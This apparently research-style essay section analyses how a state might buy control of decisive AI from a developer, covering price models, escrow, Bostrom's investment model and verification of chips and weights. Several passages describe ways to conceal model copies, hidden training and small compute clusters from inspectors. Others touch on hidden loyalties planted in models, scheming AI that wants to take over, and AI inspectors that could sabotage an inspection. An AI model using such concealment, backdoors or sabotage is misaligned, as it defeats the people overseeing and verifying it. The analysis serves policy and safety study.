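In the earlier example of Acemoglu's model, a sale added 0.3 per period because citizens no longer hid their work. The ruler's separate income, R, was 0.1. R stood for income from natural resources, but the output of machines the ruler owns has the same effect. The next table raises R and keeps everything else the same. The total is what the ruler and citizens together have after a sale, minus the cost of the citizens' effort.

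| Ruler's separate income, R | Total after a sale | Ruler's lowest price, as a share of the total | Gain from the sale, as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 17% | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 67% | 20% |
| 10 | 10.5 | 95% | 3% |
| 100 | 100.5 | 99.5% | 0.3% |

When R is 100, the citizens could still buy the machines, but they would have to pay the former ruler almost everything the machines earned. If human work became worthless, there would be no gain in output.

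This may overstate the problem, because human work could become more valuable for a while if people did the tasks that AI couldn't. In a real economy, R would depend on how many such tasks remained and who owned the machines. A developer whose AI ran in several other companies' data centres might need those companies' cooperation even after it needed very few workers.

A sale could also benefit both sides if they value wealth differently from the people in Acemoglu's model. There, everyone values each unit of income equally, so a payment from the public to the ruler only moves money around. But a ruler with 100 may hardly notice losing 69, while the same 69 could transform the lives of billions of people. If he had an 80% chance of keeping power, a γ of 0.1 and a promise that was 90% reliable, he would give up control in return for keeping 31. The sale would make him safer and everyone else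 richer, even if total output stayed the same.

Even if a holder of decisive AI doesn't need other people's work, they could still offer him sincere admiration, which he can't obtain by force. An honoured place in a free society might therefore appeal to a holder who cares about his reputation, but it would not appeal to one who is content with praise from his own machines.

### Buying before the holder is secure

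The price table strengthens the case for buying early. In the earlier example, five developers each have a one-in-five chance of winning. If they don't mind risk and the promise is 90% reliable, buying out all five costs about 111, which is more than there is to pay. If their γ is 0.5 instead, each would sell for 4.9, so all five would cost about 25. Waiting until one of them had an 80% chance of keeping power would raise the price to 79 for that developer alone.

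These savings depend on the developers judging their chances realistically. People who start AI companies probably tend to think they will win. If each of the five believed it had a 50% chance, they would want payment for chances that add up to 250%. Each would want about 31, and together they would ask for about 154.

Developers who are too pessimistic about AI's potential cause a different problem. A company that considers decisive AI impossible might refuse to sell its future control over such a system, even though in theory it should do so for almost nothing. It might not take the offer seriously, or might suspect that the government really wanted its existing business, which is already very valuable, as Anthropic's $2 trillion listing shows. The company could reasonably refuse to disrupt that business over a danger it doesn't believe in, and a government that shared its doubts would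 have no reason to offer much.

A similar question arises over AI systems that might want power. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a hypothetical system in March 2028 that would like to take over but knows it is too weak to overpower even the company that built it. Such a system has more reason to accept a deal than a stronger one would. A human developer would be in a similar position if it could see decisive AI coming but was not yet safe from governments and competitors. The comparison is limited because the developer, unlike the hypothetical system, has lawyers, property and a legal right to refuse.

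Early promises may also be less reliable. A commenter on *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* objects that AI companies can't guarantee how they will treat their models in the distant future, because nobody knows which company, if any, will have the power to keep such promises. A government that promises a developer a share of the future economy has the same problem. If the promise were only 50% reliable, the five developers with a 20% chance and a γ of 0.5 would want 16 each, or 80 together. That is still affordable, but it removes most of the saving from buying early.

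Immediate payment would avoid much of this risk but leave the buyer with nothing to withhold. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that superintelligence will eventually make contracts impossible to break. But the AI that could make the buyer's promise reliable may arrive at about the same time as the AI that makes the holder secure.

The best time to buy is therefore after a developer can see that decisive AI is within reach but before it expects to be able to hold power against everyone else. Nobody knows how long that period would last. Delaware's review of OpenAI's restructuring took about a year, and OpenAI accepted the law's authority throughout. If AI research sped up sharply, a developer could stop fearing the courts before a negotiation of that length was over.

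## Proposals for making payment and surrender credible

A buyer who makes an offer in time still has to convince the seller that the money will keep coming, and the seller has to convince the buyer that he has handed over everything. No complete scheme for doing both with AI seems to exist. But lawyers and investors know a lot about protecting money from governments, and researchers have begun to work out how inspectors could check chips and data centres.

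### Keeping the money out of the buyer's reach

With escrow, the buyer gives the money to a third party, who releases it to the seller as the seller keeps to the terms. The deposit has to be large enough to matter, as the escrow experiment found, and the buyer must not be able to take it back, as Parliament could have done with the East India Company's guarantee fund. At 5% interest, a deposit of $20 billion would pay $1 billion a year forever without further deposits from the buyer. If the buyer deposited only enough for the next five years, about $4.3 billion, and promised to top it up, more than three-quarters of the pension's value would still depend on that promise.

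Somebody also has to decide whether the seller has cheated. Taylor's deal with Nigeria left that decision to the Nigerian president. If a panel of judges decides, a deadlock favours the seller when the trustee pays unless the panel finds that the seller kept a copy of the AI, and favours the buyer when the trustee pays only once the panel has cleared the seller.

The seller could also divide his fortune between countries. Suppose any given government has a one-in-five chance of giving in to the buyer and seizing what he keeps there. If he divides the money equally among ten governments that decide independently, he still loses a fifth on average, but the chance of losing everything falls from 20% to about one in ten million. This matters most to a holder with modest wants. In the earlier price formula, a holder with a γ of 0.1 and an 80% chance of keeping power would demand everything in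 exchange for a promise that was 80% reliable. With the money in ten countries, he would accept about 14% of that. A holder with a γ of 0.5 would still want about 81%.

The calculation fails if the same pressure would sway all ten governments at once, and a buyer with decisive AI could probably apply that pressure. Spreading assets therefore protects a seller well against an ordinary government that changes its mind, but much less well against a buyer that has gained decisive AI through the deal.

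It also helps if many other people hold the same kind of claim, as the Company's shareholders and Japan's bondholders found. Bostrom compares this to multinational companies bringing in prominent local families as co-investors when they build in countries with unreliable courts. Arms manufacturers protect themselves by placing factories in important political districts. He doubts AI companies could do the same, because they would employ few people for their size and voters might blame them for unemployment, so they would need influential shareholders instead.

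### Foreign guarantors and courts

Bostrom's shutdown keys would let foreign governments respond to a broken promise with more than a diplomatic protest. For example, nine countries could each regularly send a signed message to the data centres, which would keep running only while at least four messages arrived. The data centres would stop if six or more countries withheld their messages. A seller could ask for this protection in case the buyer broke its promise.

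However, if hospitals and power grids depended on the system, six governments would be unlikely to switch it off over a missed payment to a billionaire. They might also use their keys to demand something for themselves. A mechanism that slowed the data centres by a few per cent would be a more believable threat, though a buyer with decisive AI might be able to remove it or build new data centres without it.

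Legal protection is the most familiar device. Bostrom thinks established property law may be more trustworthy and quicker to use than a newly designed arrangement, though he allows that a formal treaty could be stronger in some ways. Some American history supports his view. Roosevelt promised Churchill during the Second World War that the two countries would go on sharing atomic research, but Congress cut Britain off in 1946. An 1868 treaty reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux, but the United States took the land nine years later.

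The American constitution requires the government to pay for private property that it takes, but payment can come very late. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million to the Sioux for land seized 103 years earlier. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. A claimant can also win and receive nothing. In the 1930s Congress cancelled the government's promise to repay certain bonds in gold. The Supreme Court held in 1935 that Congress had no power to break the promise, but it awarded nothing to the bondholder who had sued, because he could not show that he had lost any purchasing power. A former holder of decisive AI might also win its case and receive nothing, and a court could help only if the buyer still obeyed it.

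### Bostrom's investment model

Bostrom's open global investment model combines several of these devices. It involves no buyout, but it shows in some detail how a state could protect very large claims on AI profits.

In his main example, a single American company lists its shares, and people and governments around the world, including those of rival powers, can buy them. No one country could hold more than perhaps 20%. Anyone could buy shares with one vote each. Shares with more votes might go only to citizens of countries that accept common rules for responsible AI, and those with the most votes to founders and other key parties. Ideally, charities that serve all of humanity would also own a significant part. The government could help this company by subsidising it or by restricting its competitors' access to chips. In another version, several companies compete.

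Safeguards against expropriation start with public pledges and lobbying. Stronger ones include treaties, shutdown keys, data centres and model weights kept abroad, and foreign holding companies that own some of the technology. The United States would also promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it, or force foreign shareholders to sell.

The government would keep its existing powers over unsafe products, collect ordinary taxes and vet staff to prevent espionage. Bostrom suggests that officials might need to work inside the company or sit on a board that constantly monitors it, because AI may advance faster than they can write rules. A risky project would go ahead only if both the company and the government approved.

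He argues that this would be fairer than a national project, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. He estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is roughly 0.90 to 0.92. For a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else, it would be 0.96.

But these figures show who owns the company and reveal little about who runs it. If 1% of the shares carry a thousand votes each and the rest carry one, the owners of that 1% have 91% of the votes. The plan could therefore secure the founders' fortunes without dispersing their control. Algon (2025), in *Open Global Investment*, rates the model low on concentration of power, yet the same comparison lists the host government and the laboratory's leaders as in control. Algon also reports the writer Wei Dai's objection that the model rewards founders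 and early investors for increasing the risk of catastrophe.

Bostrom mainly replies that critics should compare the model with realistic alternatives. A national project would exclude most of the world and remove the company's veto, and a project run by the United Nations would take power from people who could block it. He intends the model to be temporary, and governments could add stricter rules. Algon reports that he answers objections about rewards by saying that it might be bad to punish people retroactively for following the incentives they faced, and that moral blame is a better tool.

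This is a good answer to supporters of nationalisation, but it is weaker against a buyout, which would let the founders keep their money without their extra votes. The two proposals could work together, since a buyer could pay the founders to exchange their special shares for ordinary ones and rely on Bostrom's safeguards to protect the payment. With one vote per share and each country limited to 20%, no country could control the company alone, although three could together.

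It is also uncertain whether the United States could make the promises the model needs. According to Algon, Bostrom points to strong demand for American bonds as evidence that investors still trust the country's financial commitments. But a government can stop paying a former ruler while still paying its lenders, as India did with its princes, and it might do the same to a founder whose company had threatened the state.

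### Why AI is harder to surrender than an army

Witnesses who watch a seller delete a model's weights can't tell from this whether copies exist elsewhere. The weights of a model with two trillion numbers, at one byte each, make a two-terabyte file, which fits on a drive smaller than a paperback. A general's surrender is easier to verify because inspectors can count his tanks and watch his soldiers go home.

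The copy the buyer receives may also be dangerous. The seller could have given it one of the secret loyalties that Forethought warns about, which might stay hidden until he gave a particular instruction. The buyer could test it, but tests can't cover every possible instruction. Training a new model and using the old one only for narrow tasks under supervision would be safer, though a rival might catch up in the meantime. Delaying part of the payment until auditors had examined the training records would at least give the seller a reason to help the auditors.

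The people who built the system will also remember how they did it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers who matter at the frontier. Inspectors could keep track of that many people, but following their experiments would be much harder. Scher cites a finding that about half of the new methods behind two prominent models took fewer than eight H100s (widely used Nvidia AI chips) to develop, and he knows of no way to detect all clusters that small. Researchers would usually need far more chips to find out which ideas work at full scale, which would make them easier to catch.

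Scher suggests that checks on staff could include interviews, resident auditors and rewards for whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. In a buyout, the seller's own escrow could fund the reward. If the seller stood to forfeit $20 billion, an engineer who exposed a hidden copy would receive $2 billion to $6 billion at the same rates, which would make a copy hard to keep secret. The rules would have to require proof that the seller hid the copy, because someone might plant one to claim the money. These checks will also become less useful if AI systems take over the research, because AI systems are easier to copy and hide than human researchers.

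### What inspectors could establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how a state uses thousands of AI chips. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like electricity use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. States could use these human methods fairly soon, but a state being checked could probably evade the technical ones until engineers have done much more work on them.

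*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter outside the chips can detect training hidden in a data centre that claims only to run finished models. The best concealment method in the paper was still undetected after a day in about one run in seven, and it needed 93% more computing to train the model equally well. Such a meter would help a buyer catch a seller who was training a successor. It would help less against a seller who secretly runs an old copy, since that requires no training.

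Inspectors also can't watch data centres they don't know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the problem into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They think the first two are feasible. An inspector who is unsure what a known site is doing can have it switched off. Governments can track new chips from the factory because only a handful of companies make the essential parts of advanced chips.

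Finding hidden chips is much harder. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for such a small building. One program that searches satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape notice if its owner is actively hiding it. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10-megawatt detection limit comes from a single public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

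Epoch AI was reportedly able to name the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for. Some could be in unusual places, such as the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images would reveal chips there, though it is unclear whether anyone could build an underwater site large enough to train a leading model.

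A buyer may not need to find every chip. A hidden site with 100,000 chips, each about as powerful as an H100 on average, has only about 0.5% of the world's computing capacity. A former holder who ran an old copy of the AI there could do serious damage, but would probably lose to a buyer with a hundred times as many chips and a newer model. The danger grows if better methods let a small site do what once took a large one.

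*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that states could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, given enough political will, but that most of the methods need years of research first. Verifying a buyout in the next few years would therefore depend heavily on the seller's employees.

### An exchange in ten steps

If the two sides exchanged control and money gradually, neither would have to trust the other with everything at once. Suppose complete control is worth 200 to the buyer and the price is 100. In each of ten steps, the seller hands over a tenth of his computing capacity, worth 20 to the buyer, and the buyer then pays 10.

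Suppose the seller gives up control in ten steps and the buyer owes 10 for each. If the buyer stops paying after the first handover, it saves 10 but loses nine further steps that would each have earned it 10. After the last handover, no steps remain to lose, so the buyer keeps the final 10. The seller expects this and withholds the last tenth. The ninth step then becomes the final one, and the same reasoning applies to it and to every earlier step, so the exchange never starts. A deposit of slightly more than 10 in escrow prevents this, because a buyer that cheated at any step would forfeit more than it saved. If the seller handed over everything at once, the deposit would have to be more than 100.

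This works if power shifts in proportion to the chips handed over. It may not, because the side with more than half the capacity might be able to overpower the other. The table compares the two cases from the buyer's side, just after a handover and before the payment for it. It assumes that an attack costs the buyer 30 and that the buyer does not take back money it has already paid.

| Handovers so far | Gain from completing the deal | Gain from attacking, if each tenth adds 10 points to the chance of winning | Gain from attacking, if a majority always wins |
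|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 | 30 | −30 |
| 5 | 140 | 70 | 70 |
| 6 | 150 | 90 | 170 |

If each tenth of the capacity adds equally to the buyer's strength, attacking is never worthwhile. But if holding a majority is decisive, the buyer does best by attacking after the sixth handover and taking the rest. A deposit no longer deters the attack, because a buyer with decisive AI could probably also overpower whoever holds the deposit. The seller expects the attack and refuses to make the sixth handover. The buyer could offer to pay the remaining 50 before that handover, but a seller who still had half the capacity could take the money and stop.

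Splitting the exchange into smaller steps doesn't solve the problem. In an exchange with a thousand steps, the step that gave the buyer a majority would transfer only 0.1% of the capacity but would still decide who was in control. The weights make the problem worse, because the buyer needs only one copy to run the system on chips it already owns.

A better approach might be to give each tenth of the capacity to a different custodian. After six steps, the seller would have 40% and no custodian more than 10%, so nobody could dominate alone. The weights would have to stay encrypted, with keys that worked only if several custodians used them together. No single handover would be decisive, but the custodians could still conspire, and the public would have to trust that enough of them would refuse.

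### AI as the enforcer

An AI strong enough to overpower states might also be strong enough to hold both sides to a bargain. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could keep institutions faithful to fixed goals for millions of years or longer. Human institutions change as their members die and successors interpret the rules differently. AI officials need not die, and an institution can preserve digital instructions almost perfectly by correcting several copies against each other. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of an error at a given point, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. If an unforeseen case arose, the institution could restart a stored copy of the original AI and ask it what the rules meant.

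The argument assumes that engineers can make AI pursue the goals they intend and that no outside power can destroy the institution. If both assumptions hold, the same system could pay the former holder's pension and prevent him from returning to power.

Whoever controls the system that enforces the deal holds the power that the seller gave up. If the buyer can change the system's instructions, the buyer can cancel the seller's pension. If the seller can change them, he hasn't surrendered anything. If neither can, the system itself holds that power, and nobody can correct a mistake in its goals. Such a system would also bind people born long after the deal, who might reasonably object to paying the seller's descendants forever.

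The two sides could limit the danger by giving the enforcer a narrow task, such as managing the pension fund. Baker and colleagues urge caution with verification tools that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. This is sensible, but an enforcer strong enough to restrain a buyer with decisive AI would itself be decisive AI and could threaten others.

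AI seems more useful as an inspector than as an enforcer. Scher describes AI reviewers that could read a company's code and report only violations, without revealing its secrets. In a buyout, a reviewer could examine the seller's records for signs of a hidden copy, and both sides could then watch the operators delete the reviewer. They would still need a reviewer they both trusted, and Scher warns that such a system might be tricked or might sabotage the inspection. But an inspector's mistake would do less damage than an enforcer's, because people would still decide how to respond to the report.

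### How the fortune could buy power back

A seller who keeps no copy of the AI could still regain influence legally by financing candidates, buying newspapers and hiring former officials. The lobbying that Bostrom recommends to protect AI companies from nationalisation would work just as well on whoever runs the AI after a sale. At 5% interest, a fortune of $100 billion earns about $10 billion over a two-year American election cycle. The research group OpenSecrets estimated total spending on the 2024 federal elections at nearly $16 billion, so the interest alone could cover well over half of that amount.

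American law does little to stop a seller from using his payment to buy political influence, because since 1976 the Supreme Court has struck down limits on what people spend independently on politics or on their own campaigns. The contract could instead require him to forfeit part of his deposit if he ran for office, made political donations or owned news organisations. Courts might hesitate to enforce a promise to give up political speech, though, and his relatives could spend the money for him.

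Taxes could slowly reduce the fortune, but a seller would want protection against them. Algon reports that Bostrom would accept higher taxes but not rates close to 100%. In *Limitarianism* (2024), the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns argues that nobody should have more than about 10 million dollars, pounds or euros, partly because great wealth buys political power. Her limit would protect the public well but leave a buyer with almost nothing to offer a billionaire.

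The buyer could pay less in cash and more in things that are hard to turn into influence, such as lifelong protection or the budget of a laboratory with independent trustees. A holder who wanted the money so he could stay powerful would probably refuse, and the buyer would at least learn this before paying him.
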